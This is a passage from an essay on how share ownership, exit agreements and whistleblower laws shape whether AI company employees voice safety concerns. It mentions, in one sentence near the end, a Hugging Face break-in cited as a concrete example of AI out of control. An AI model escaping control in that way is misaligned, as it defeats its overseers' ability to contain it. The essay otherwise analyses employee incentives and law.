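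Owning shares also gives people more reason to hold some beliefs than others. A shareholder has more to gain from believing that their own company is more careful than its rivals, that stopping alone would be useless, or that the latest model is ready to release. A senior employee can put the chance of extinction from AI at 25% and still believe all of these things, so thinking AI is extremely dangerous need not make them want their company to do anything that would lower its share price. These beliefs may be true, but an employee with a large stake should check them most carefully, preferably with the help of someone who doesn't work there.

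An AI company could find out how much owning shares affects its employees' judgement. In OpenAI's October 2025 tender offer, employees could sell only shares they had held for at least two years, so those who had held theirs for 23 months couldn't sell, while those who had held theirs for 25 months could. The two groups were probably otherwise similar. A year later, OpenAI could have asked both groups in an anonymous survey how safe its models were and whether it should slow down. If those who had been able to sell were noticeably more worried, the shares would be the most likely reason.

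## Does owning shares keep people from speaking out?

An employee who sees a danger may still stay silent if speaking out could cost them millions of dollars. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees in writing with such a loss if they criticized the company. It has since withdrawn the threat, but AI companies still have less explicit ways to penalize critics financially.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

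OpenAI used to pay its staff partly in profit participation units, which entitled them to some of the company's future profits and worked much like shares. The units vested over time, but OpenAI kept unusual power over them even after they vested. Business Insider reports that Altman signed incorporation papers, dated April 10, 2023, that gave the company handling OpenAI's equity almost unlimited discretion over former employees' units.

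Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, on the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees to sign. The agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the departing employees had seven days to decide.

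Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. He risked losing his vested equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put that equity at nearly $2 million. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, a round-up of that spring's departures, it made up 85% of his family's net worth, so losing it would have left them with roughly $350,000. He was still bound by the confidentiality promise he made when he joined, so refusing to sign only left him free to criticise OpenAI without revealing its secrets.

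Vox published its first article in mid-May. Altman apologised the next day and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not they signed. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he hadn't known about it. A few days later, Vox published documents that made his denial hard to believe. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that the documents carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. He may not have read everything he signed, but the provision was important.

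OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from the promises they had already made. If it kept its word about vested equity, Kokotajlo did not lose his. Accounts in which he "gave up" his equity describe what he expected to happen when he refused to sign.

The threat probably worked well while it lasted, even though OpenAI says it never followed through. William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, resigned that February. *OpenAI Exodus* notes that when someone asked him why, he answered "no comment". By June he was publicly calling for AI companies to let their staff speak. His earlier silence may have had other causes, but a lifelong ban on criticism that also forbids mentioning the ban would produce this kind of answer.

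### What a company can still take away

OpenAI's promise doesn't cover unvested equity, which employees still lose when they resign or get fired. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in equity. An engineer with three years of unvested grants could lose about $735,000 to $950,000 if fired for speaking out, and more if the share price had risen since the company made the grants.

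OpenAI also decides who may sell vested shares in its tender offers. CNBC reported in June 2024 that OpenAI had let current employees sell up to $10 million in shares but former employees only $2 million, and that it then promised both groups the same limit. Employees who remember the earlier rule may still wonder how critics will be treated in the next sale. Anthropic loses this control over its employees' shares as the lock-up on them ends.

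A safety researcher may also need a reference. A handful of companies train the most capable models, their senior staff often know each other, and a phone call can end a job application without leaving evidence. Gitau and colleagues point out that many employees hold visas that depend on their employer, so losing the job could also mean leaving the country.

These threats would work just as well if the company paid in cash. A $2 million retention bonus payable over two years would give an employee as much reason to keep quiet as $2 million of unvested shares. Shares add another reason, because a damaging disclosure could lower their price.

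OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 shows why employees might worry about speaking out. Tomek Korbak had been a contact for METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Mikita Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning readable to humans. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety groups. The third, Jasmine Wang, said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes.

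OpenAI said that all three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few details, so neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to call an outside evaluator can tell who is right. A company needs to be able to fire people who leak, since the same staff may know how to steal a model or misuse a dangerous one. But the three researchers said they feared the company's messages about the case had already discouraged people from speaking openly.

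Leopold Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI reprimanded him for sharing a memo about poor security with its board, and later, in 2024, fired him for leaking a document with nothing secret in it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who summarises this account in *OpenAI #8*, warns that it is only Aschenbrenner's side of the story.

Many people at AI companies do speak out, as Hubinger and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did. But Hubinger gave an opinion without revealing any secrets, and several of the industry's leaders also signed the letter. Telling an outsider that your own company skipped a safety test takes more courage. We also can't tell from the number of people who speak out how many others kept quiet.

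### Evidence from accounting fraud

Economists have studied the same problem among people who know their employer is lying about its accounts. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (2016), by Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, compares American companies accused of misreporting with similar companies that nobody had accused. While the misreporting was going on, the accused companies granted ordinary employees more stock options than the other companies did, and more than they themselves granted in other years. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation.

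Options give employees a particularly strong reason to keep quiet. Suppose an employee has the right to buy shares at $80 and the price is $100, so each option would bring in $20 today. If a scandal cuts the price to $80, a share loses 20% of its value, but the option would now bring in nothing. The price could still recover, but only if the company survives the scandal.

This study is probably the closest we have to a direct answer, but it doesn't prove that options kept employees quiet. Companies may be more likely to misreport when they are growing fast, which is also when they offer new hires generous grants. Employees with options might have less reason to look for fraud, or might leave less often, so that there are fewer former employees with a grudge. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because exposing false accounts nearly always hurts the share price, whereas Anthropic listed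 successfully two months after its own staff warned of extinction.

Money can also encourage people to talk. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market.

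Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, against 14% in other industries. This is probably because health care companies do a lot of business with the government. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, and its employees may find fraud easier to recognise, but a gap this large suggests that the money helps.

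Of the employee whistleblowers the researchers could identify, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. These whistleblowers had exposed real scandals at big companies, so the figure may overstate the risk of raising a concern privately with a manager. But it does suggest that employees are realistic to expect trouble if they go public.

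Later studies of rewards have mostly found similar results. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021) that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits under the False Claims Act, and they saw no sign that the additional cases were mostly worthless. In a laboratory experiment for *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo let participants report a law-breaking manager whose conduct harmed others. Rewards made participants considerably more likely to report.

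Small rewards may backfire. For *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel gave more than 2,000 employees imaginary cases of misconduct. A reward added little, and could even discourage reporting, when people found the misconduct morally offensive, but a large reward helped when they cared less about it. Most people who fear that AI will kill everyone already have a moral reason to speak, so they probably need protection from a large loss more than a bonus.

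### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, two weeks after OpenAI withdrew its exit terms, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They argued that whistleblower laws did little to protect them because these laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

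Six of the 13 signatories withheld their names. Five of the 13 still worked at a frontier company, and Neel Nanda was the only one of them to sign openly. The other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously even though the company had already promised not to touch vested equity.

The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreement may ban criticism about risks, and the company may not punish such criticism by interfering with vested financial benefits.
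2. Current and former employees get a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company supports open criticism and lets people raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company does not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

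The last principle is the most demanding, because a company that accepts it agrees in advance that employees may sometimes publish its secrets and have some say in deciding when. The signatories limited this by agreeing to use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. The first principle protects only vested benefits, so a company could follow it and still cancel $2 million of unvested shares by firing the critic who holds them.

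No frontier company appears to have adopted all four. OpenAI has partly adopted the first by dropping its ban on criticism, and in October 2024 it published its internal policy for raising concerns, which includes an anonymous hotline. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said that people who had signed them were free to disclose that fact. In its safety policy that October, it promised that such clauses would not stop employees from raising safety concerns publicly. These promises are useful, but a company can usually rewrite its own policies.

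Outside pressure has produced some firmer commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to METR (2026), signatories promise not to retaliate against workers who report serious risks to the authorities, and to tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year. California also requires companies to let risk staff report dangers anonymously inside the company. This meets part of the second principle, but the law doesn't require the independent organisation that the letter called for.

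A reporting policy helps only if employees know about it and trust it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which Koch founded, paraphrases an American insider who didn't know the company's procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. In AIWI's preliminary survey results, very few insiders trusted the government to act quickly and knowledgeably on a report. The group campaigns for stronger protections and gave no exact percentages, so this is only a rough indication. But asking the legal department how to report the company is awkward, which is a good reason for companies to explain the procedure to all employees before anyone asks.

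### What the law protects

LawAI, a legal research institute, writes that the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers helped persuade lawmakers to fill the gap the letter described, since releasing a dangerous model may be legal. California passed the first state law specifically for frontier AI, and Illinois and New York followed.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
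| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Risk staff; other California employees if a law is broken | Specific and substantial danger of catastrophe; breaches of law | State attorney general, federal authorities, some managers and colleagues |
| Illinois' SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Mainly risk staff | Much the same | The same kinds of recipient, plus the state emergency agency; possibly the public |
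| New York's general labour law, already in force | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety; breaches of law | Managers and public bodies |
| EU whistleblower directive, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers under EU law, including contractors | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | Employers and authorities; the public as a last resort |
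| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed | Employees, former employees and contractors | Substantial and specific danger; breaches of federal law | Managers, regulators, the attorney general and Congress |

California's special protection for employees who warn about danger covers only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must involve a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers that a model could help someone poison a reservoir doesn't get this protection, although other laws might help. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified.

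All employees in California have better protection when they report that their company has broken the law. SB 53 requires a large company to publish a safety framework and follow it. METR notes that the framework's commitments are legally binding and that California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking one. Any California employee may therefore report a broken commitment to the government as a breach of law. Breaking a promise that an executive made in a meeting or on a podcast probably isn't illegal, unless the promise was a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

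An employee who qualifies under SB 53 can sue if the company retaliates against them for making a report. The employee must first show that the report contributed to the company's decision. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues and can make it pay the employee's legal fees. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) approves of the requirement to tell workers about their rights but thinks the law doesn't protect enough people.

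Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely modelled on the California and New York ones, with stronger duties on internal reporting. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also exempts risk staff's reports from freedom of information requests, so journalists and employers can't obtain them that way. METR found another unusual provision, which changed the state's general whistleblower law to ban retaliation for disclosing breaches of the act but doesn't say who must receive the disclosure. It may protect someone who goes to the press. But the act doesn't require companies in Illinois to follow a safety framework until 2028, and few frontier researchers work there.

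New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mostly concerns what companies must publish and report. Workers there get more help from the state's older labour law, which protects those who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They generally have to try to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent. A worker who wins a retaliation case can get their job back, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages.

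The EU directive protects workers who go public if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent danger, or if the authorities have failed to act in time. No American law on AI clearly does this. But most staff of OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. It would help far more people than California's law does, because employees anywhere in the country, whatever their job, could report a substantial and specific danger without having to show that it might kill dozens of people. If a company retaliated, they could get their jobs back and double their lost pay, and the company couldn't force them into private arbitration. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* prefers it to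 California's law, partly because it also respects companies' legitimate interests, such as trade secrets.

The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed similar protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and a draft of a broader AI law included its own version. Congress had passed none of the three by late August.

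Sayidali and colleagues support the federal bill but want three changes. They want it to punish companies for asking people to sign illegal gag clauses, because a government study in March found that such clauses discourage reporting even when no court would enforce them. They also want it to cover outside testers, who can lose access to a model if they find something embarrassing, and to state explicitly that taking back equity is retaliation. Gitau and colleagues also object to wording that protects a warning about danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond", because a company could cite almost any response as a defence.

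Even if OpenAI's three dismissed researchers were right about why they lost their jobs, these American laws might not have protected their conversations with outsiders. None of the laws clearly lists a private evaluator such as METR among those to whom an employee may report. The "Right to Warn" letter had asked for such a channel, to a suitable independent organisation with relevant expertise. The researchers say they were only doing their jobs, so they may not have seen themselves as whistleblowers.

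### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's listing in November gave its employees some older and stronger protections. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, bans listed companies from retaliating against workers who report suspected fraud on shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. If a company fires workers for reporting, the law is meant to get them their jobs back and compensate them for lost pay and other losses. They have to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, whereas the federal AI bill would normally allow six years.

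To use this law, an employee has to connect the danger to investors. Suppose Anthropic told shareholders it ran a certain safety test before every release, and an employee knew it had skipped the test on its latest model. If a reasonable investor would care, the false statement might be fraud, and reporting it would probably qualify. An employee who only thought the test was too easy would have a much weaker case.

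The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, also offers 10% to 30% of the money collected to someone who gives the SEC original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Workers who suffer retaliation for reporting to the SEC can claim double back pay. These rules cover private companies too, but a listed company makes many more detailed statements to investors, so more of its statements could turn out to be false.

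The SEC also bans companies from obstructing people who want to contact it, including by making them sign a gag agreement. A company can break this rule even if nobody obeys the agreement. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of such cases in the 2024 fiscal year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's agreements broke the rule.

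A strongly worded whistleblower law may not work in practice. Gitau and colleagues note that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress had to amend the law. AI companies often have complicated structures too, so how a law defines "employer" could matter as much as the size of its penalties.

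### What speaking would cost one researcher

Suppose that a researcher assesses risks at a listed AI company in San Francisco. She earns a salary of $300,000 and has $2 million of unvested shares, which will vest evenly over the next two years. She discovers that the company released a model without a safety test that its published framework had promised. In money alone:

expected cost = chance of losing her job × unvested shares × proportion she doesn't recover

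With invented probabilities, her choices look like this:

| What she does | Chance of losing her job | Proportion of shares recovered if she does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports anonymously inside the company | 3% | 30% | $42,000 |
| Tells her manager | 10% | 30% | $140,000 |
| Reports to California's attorney general | 15% | 40% | $180,000 |
| Tells a journalist and gives her name | 80% | 10% | $1,440,000 |
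| Resigns and then speaks | 100% | 0% | $2,000,000 |

The law protects the first three choices, which also cost the employee the least, but if the company and the attorney general do nothing, nobody else will hear about the skipped test. The last two choices reach the public but cost her around ten times as much as talking to her manager, so an employee who follows her financial incentives will raise the warning where the company can most easily ignore it.

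If the company misled investors about the test, she could also go to the SEC. Suppose this carries the same risks as going to the attorney general, but also a 5% chance that the company pays a $20 million penalty and she receives 10% of it. That reward is worth $100,000 on average and would reduce her expected cost from $180,000 to $80,000. California's fine wouldn't help her, because the state pays no such reward. At $1 million, the fine would also be tiny for a company with Anthropic's revenue.

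These figures may overstate her loss. The unvested shares are partly payment for two years of work she hasn't done yet, and another company would pay her for those years. If a rival offered her $1.5 million of stock over the same period, she would lose only $500,000 by moving, and every cost in the table would fall by three-quarters. But a rival might hesitate to hire someone who has just told a newspaper about her employer's mistakes. Her loss could also be larger, since the table leaves out her salary, her legal bills and the effect on her health of a long fight with a rich company.

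The federal bill would help her much more if courts counted unvested shares as back pay. If the company fires her for reporting and she finds no other work for two years, she loses $600,000 in salary and $2 million in shares, or $2.6 million. Double back pay comes to $1.2 million if courts count only her salary, which is less than half of her loss. If they also count the shares, it comes to $5.2 million, so even a 50% chance of winning would cover her loss on average. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to mention equity explicitly in the bill, because the case law is thin and contested.

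She can improve her chances by talking to a lawyer before she talks to anyone else. METR lists organisations that help AI whistleblowers find one, sometimes for free, and at least one fund that helps with legal costs. A lawyer could tell her whether the broken promise was illegal, who may receive her report and which documents she can safely keep, since a mistake about any of these could leave her report without legal protection.

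She might also be tempted to wait. Her shares vest at about $83,000 a month, so after a year she would have only half as much to lose. Meanwhile, the company would have spent that year using a model it never properly tested. And because companies usually give valued employees new grants before the old ones run out, she could easily have another $2 million unvested by then.

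## What selling shares or quitting changes at the company

Coxon has kept his OpenAI shares. The simplest defence is that giving them up would change nothing at OpenAI. If they were worth $2 million, they would be about 0.0002% of a company valued at $852 billion.

The proportions at Anthropic are similar. A researcher who sells $2 million of shares sells about 0.00013% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly its value at the share price on November 23. If employees sold all the stock they have pledged to charity, the sale would come to about $23 billion, or 1.5% of the company. (Nolan reports that Anthropic's value has since slipped closer to $1 trillion, which would make both percentages about half as large again.)

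When an Anthropic employee sells existing shares, another investor pays the employee, and the company has as much cash as before to spend on chips and engineers. Selling can therefore affect the company only indirectly. It might make raising money more expensive by lowering the share price, persuade other people that the company's work is shameful, or change who holds votes.

### The effect on the cost of new money

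If a company's share price falls by 10%, it has to issue about 11% more shares to raise the same amount of money or to pay staff the same amount in stock. Existing shareholders then own a smaller part of the company, so some projects that looked worthwhile at the old price no longer do.

Two finance professors have estimated how large this effect is. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, compare a market in which all investors are alike with one in which some of them refuse to own certain companies. The remaining investors have to hold more of the shunned companies' shares than they otherwise would, and they want a lower price for doing so. A lower price means a higher return for the buyer, which is what new capital costs the company. Berk and van Binsbergen's 2023 slides give an approximate formula:

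extra return investors demand = P × V × (g ÷ (1 − g)) × (1 − r²)

P is the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, historically about 6%. V is the shunned companies' fraction of the stock market's value, and g is the fraction of investors' money that belongs to people who shun them. The correlation r measures how closely the shunned shares move with the rest of the market.

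For American companies left out of a well-known index of socially responsible shares, V was 27% and r was 0.93. Funds that invest on social grounds held about 2% of the money. This gives:

6% × 27% × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) = about 0.0044%

A company whose investors had wanted 8% a year would now have to offer 8.0044%. The effect is this small mainly because shunned and acceptable shares are highly correlated, so ordinary investors will swap one for the other for very little extra return. Even with g at 33%, the highest estimate the professors found, the extra return is only about a tenth of a percentage point. They think socially responsible investors would need to own more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect.

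Share prices seem to support this. Berk and van Binsbergen studied companies that joined or left the responsible index between 2002 and 2021. Joining raised a company's share price by about 0.24%, too little to distinguish from chance.

The model has one period, and its investors care only about risk and return, except for those who refuse to own the shunned companies. No investor in the model changes their mind because someone else sold. It also covers large groups of companies, whereas Anthropic's shares are much more volatile than a group and move less closely with the market. The full formula allows for this by multiplying the result by the square of the shares' volatility relative to the market's.

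Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic makes up 2% of the stock market, has a correlation of 0.5 with the rest of it, and has shares four times as volatile as the market. Suppose also that employees who own 1.5% of the company sell all their shares. If we treat that 1.5% as g, investors would demand an annual return about 0.022 percentage points higher. If Anthropic then raised another $81 billion, as it did at its listing, the extra return would come to about $18 million a year, compared with revenue of $67 billion. This stretches the formula well beyond its original use, but the estimate would have to be a hundred times too low before the company needed to worry.

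OpenAI employees have already sold about this much of their company. In October 2025 they sold $6.6 billion of stock, roughly 1.3% of OpenAI at the tender offer's $500 billion valuation. OpenAI had no trouble raising money afterwards, and its valuation rose to $852 billion. The comparison isn't perfect, since investors had agreed to buy before the employees sold. But a mass sale at Anthropic wouldn't be much of a shock either. Up to 303 million shares, worth about $27 billion at the November 23 price, come out of its lock-up on December 15 alone, and investors have known about that release since they read the prospectus.

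Refusing to buy newly issued shares does withhold money from the company, but Berk and van Binsbergen expect this to change little when a project is profitable, because other investors will fund it. They see more promise in paying for useful projects that would otherwise lose money, which is closer to what a donor to AI safety does.

### South Africa, oil and coal

In the 1970s and 1980s, American universities, churches and pension funds sold shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, found hardly any effect of this pressure on the companies' share prices or on South Africa's own markets, though campaigners often cite South Africa as proof that divestment works.

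South Africa's worst financial trouble came from lenders. In 1985 Chase Manhattan and other foreign banks refused to renew short-term loans, and the government had to suspend repayments on much of its debt. The banks had good commercial reasons to stop lending to a country in revolt, although campaigners had also been pressing them for years. Unlike someone who sells a share, the banks withheld money that South Africa needed at once and couldn't easily get elsewhere.

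The divestment campaign probably achieved more in politics. It gave students and churchgoers something to demand from institutions close to home, and it kept apartheid in the news. In 1986 Congress imposed sanctions over President Reagan's veto. It is hard to say how much divestment contributed, since Americans were also seeing television footage of South African police shooting protesters.

The fossil fuel divestment campaign spread through American universities from 2012. *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013) predicted that sales by universities and public pension funds would have little direct effect on oil companies' share prices. It argued that stigma mattered more. A company with a bad enough reputation may struggle to recruit staff and influence politicians, and restrictive laws had followed almost every earlier campaign the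 paper reviewed. But campaigns tend to grow when the public is already turning against an industry, so the laws might have come anyway.

The best evidence that withholding money can work comes from coal. *Can Finance Save the World?* (Green and Vallee, 2022) studied banks that promised to stop lending to coal companies. Companies that relied on these banks borrowed less and became more likely to close coal plants. But coal was a declining industry with few other lenders, while investors have been competing to put money into AI.

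An employee who sells shares to stigmatise an AI company has to say publicly that this is the reason. Nobody took the 600 OpenAI employees who sold shares for protesters, because people also sell for ordinary reasons, such as buying a house. A public protest sale could influence potential recruits, and AI companies depend on recruits more than oil companies do. But an employee who sells in protest and stays in the job will struggle to persuade a student that working there is shameful.

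### Could employees use their votes instead?

The usual alternative to selling is to keep the shares and vote for better behaviour. Economists call leaving "exit" and staying to press for change "voice". Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) found in *Exit versus Voice* that if most investors care even slightly about other people, voice produces the best result for society, while exit does so only if everybody cares a lot. If most investors are purely selfish, exit works better than voice, though neither generally produces the best result.

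*Exit vs. Voice* (2020) summarizes a model in which divestment has a limited effect because it works through share prices. If 10% of investors sell their shares in polluting companies, fewer than 10% of companies clean up, because the lower price attracts selfish buyers. If investors care about others roughly as much as people do in experiments, none of them divest unless the pollution is extremely harmful. Human extinction would presumably be harmful enough, so in this model divestment is more plausible for AI companies than for companies in most other industries.

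Voice works better because a vote that decides the outcome affects the whole company, however few shares the voter owns. Broccardo and colleagues assume that shareholders vote as if their own vote will be decisive, and that they know what is at stake. A shareholder then supports a safer policy if:

weight given to other people × net benefit to society > own loss

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a vote would delay a model and cut Anthropic's value by 10%, or $150 billion, but lower the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. That would save 800,000 lives on average. If a life is worth $1 million, the net benefit is $650 billion. A shareholder who values a dollar of benefit to society at only a millionth of a dollar to themselves would still give up as much as $650,000 for the delay.

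A saver with $5,000 of Anthropic shares in a pension fund would vote for it despite losing $500, and a researcher with $5 million of shares would vote for it despite losing $500,000. A founder with $20 billion of shares would lose $2 billion and vote against it, unless they valued a dollar of benefit to society at more than about a third of a cent. That threshold is still low, but it's about 3,000 times higher than the one that is enough for the other two. Broccardo and colleagues similarly conclude that small, diversified shareholders have the best incentives to address pollution, while large shareholders and managers with stock options are too reluctant to act.

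At Anthropic, the founders' special share outvotes all the ordinary shares combined on most matters. If ordinary shares have equal votes, employees with 1.5% of them control about 0.75% of the total vote. Employees also can't elect most of the board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust does that.

OpenAI's employees have even less say through their shares. Tyler Whitmer, a critic of the restructuring, explains in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that the OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. Broccardo and colleagues mention the same two obstacles to voice: one person may have a majority of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook's parent company, or the company may be private.

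Neither a worried employee nor the investors who buy the employee's shares can outvote the founders, so in practice a sale doesn't give less careful people control. In theory, it makes the shareholders slightly less careful as a group, because the buyers probably care less about extinction than the employee did.

### Withdrawing work

Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so each one is about 0.02% of the staff. For an employee who owns $2 million of shares, that is about 150 times their percentage of the company's ownership. The company also depends far more on its researchers than on any one small shareholder, because people who can train its models are harder to find than buyers for its stock.

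Even so, one resignation rarely slows the work much. Suppose a company has 50 researchers who know how to train its largest models. One leaves, and finding an equally good replacement takes three months. The team loses 0.5% of its work for the year, or about two days. If ten leave together and replacing them takes nine months because good candidates are scarce, the team loses 15%, or nearly eight weeks. (These numbers are invented too, and they assume that everyone contributes equally.)

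A single departure can slow a company more if the researcher is the only one who understands some essential part of the system, or leaves in the middle of a training run. The effect can be smaller if colleagues take over the most urgent tasks and drop work that didn't matter. If the researcher joins a rival, the first company slows down a little but the industry as a whole doesn't.

Anthropic probably lost little when Coxon left after four months. But he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, so any delay his leaving caused, however small, was to work that makes models more capable.

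### Leaving together, or threatening to

The most successful threat of mass resignation in AI came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He returned within five days.

That threat worked because nearly everyone signed, the demand was simple, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. It was also in the employees' financial interest, because investors had been about to buy their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman. Employees who threaten to leave unless their company slows down would be risking their shares instead of protecting them.

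Google's employees had some success with a smaller protest in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, but it was a small one that Google could drop without giving up its main business. Turner failed to stop Google's Pentagon deal this year.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI together, mainly because they felt its leaders weren't taking the danger of AI seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such powerful technology. OpenAI lost some of its best researchers, and their departure created another company racing to build the same technology. That is a risk whenever talented people leave together and still want to work on AI.

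There is no public record of anyone organising a joint or conditional resignation at a frontier company to slow AI down. More than 1,000 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but they didn't say they would leave if nothing happened.

In a conditional resignation, researchers could privately promise a lawyer or nonprofit that they will resign on a certain date if the company refuses a specific demand, such as letting outsiders test its next model before release. The lawyer or nonprofit would keep the names secret until, say, 300 people had signed. If fewer signed, the promises would lapse, and nobody would have risked their job by going first.

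Suppose a researcher would lose $2 million of unvested shares by leaving. If she resigns alone, she loses the shares and almost certainly changes nothing. If she signs the conditional promise, she has to resign only if 300 people sign and the company still refuses to change its policy. There may be a 20% chance that 300 people sign, and then a 50% chance that the company gives in. That gives her a 10% chance of having to resign, for an expected loss of $200,000, and a 10% chance that the policy changes. These probabilities are guesses, but the promise is cheaper and more likely to work than resigning alone.

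The plan still has serious problems. Researchers may sign and then stay when the date arrives, especially if the company offers them more money. The company might also find out who is organising it. American labour law protects many employees who act together over working conditions, but it generally excludes supervisors, and it isn't clear that a demand about product safety would count. And if only the most cautious people leave, the company may become more reckless.

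The threat also weakens if AI takes over more of the research. If Coxon is right that technical people have about a year left to contribute, researchers who want to use their labour as leverage have about as long to organise.

### What followed Coxon's resignation

Coxon's resignation probably had more effect outside Anthropic than inside it. He wrote his seven posts on the evening of September 8. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) put their views above 150 million on September 10, and paddo put them at 169 million by September 13. That was 28 times the audience for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, although Leike had helped lead its work on controlling superintelligence and also left over safety.

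Giving up shares can't explain the difference, because Coxon told Mills about his unvested Anthropic stock in an interview on September 9, after the posts had reached most of their audience. His lack of a stake may still have affected how people judged the warning afterwards. Forlini suggests better explanations: the break-in at Hugging Face had given people a concrete example of AI out of control, many were already anxious about jobs and data centres, and Hubinger quickly confirmed that Anthropic's staff feared extinction.

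Hubinger and Marks were replying to Coxon, so he clearly prompted what they said, or at least when they said it. Attributing other events to him requires more care.

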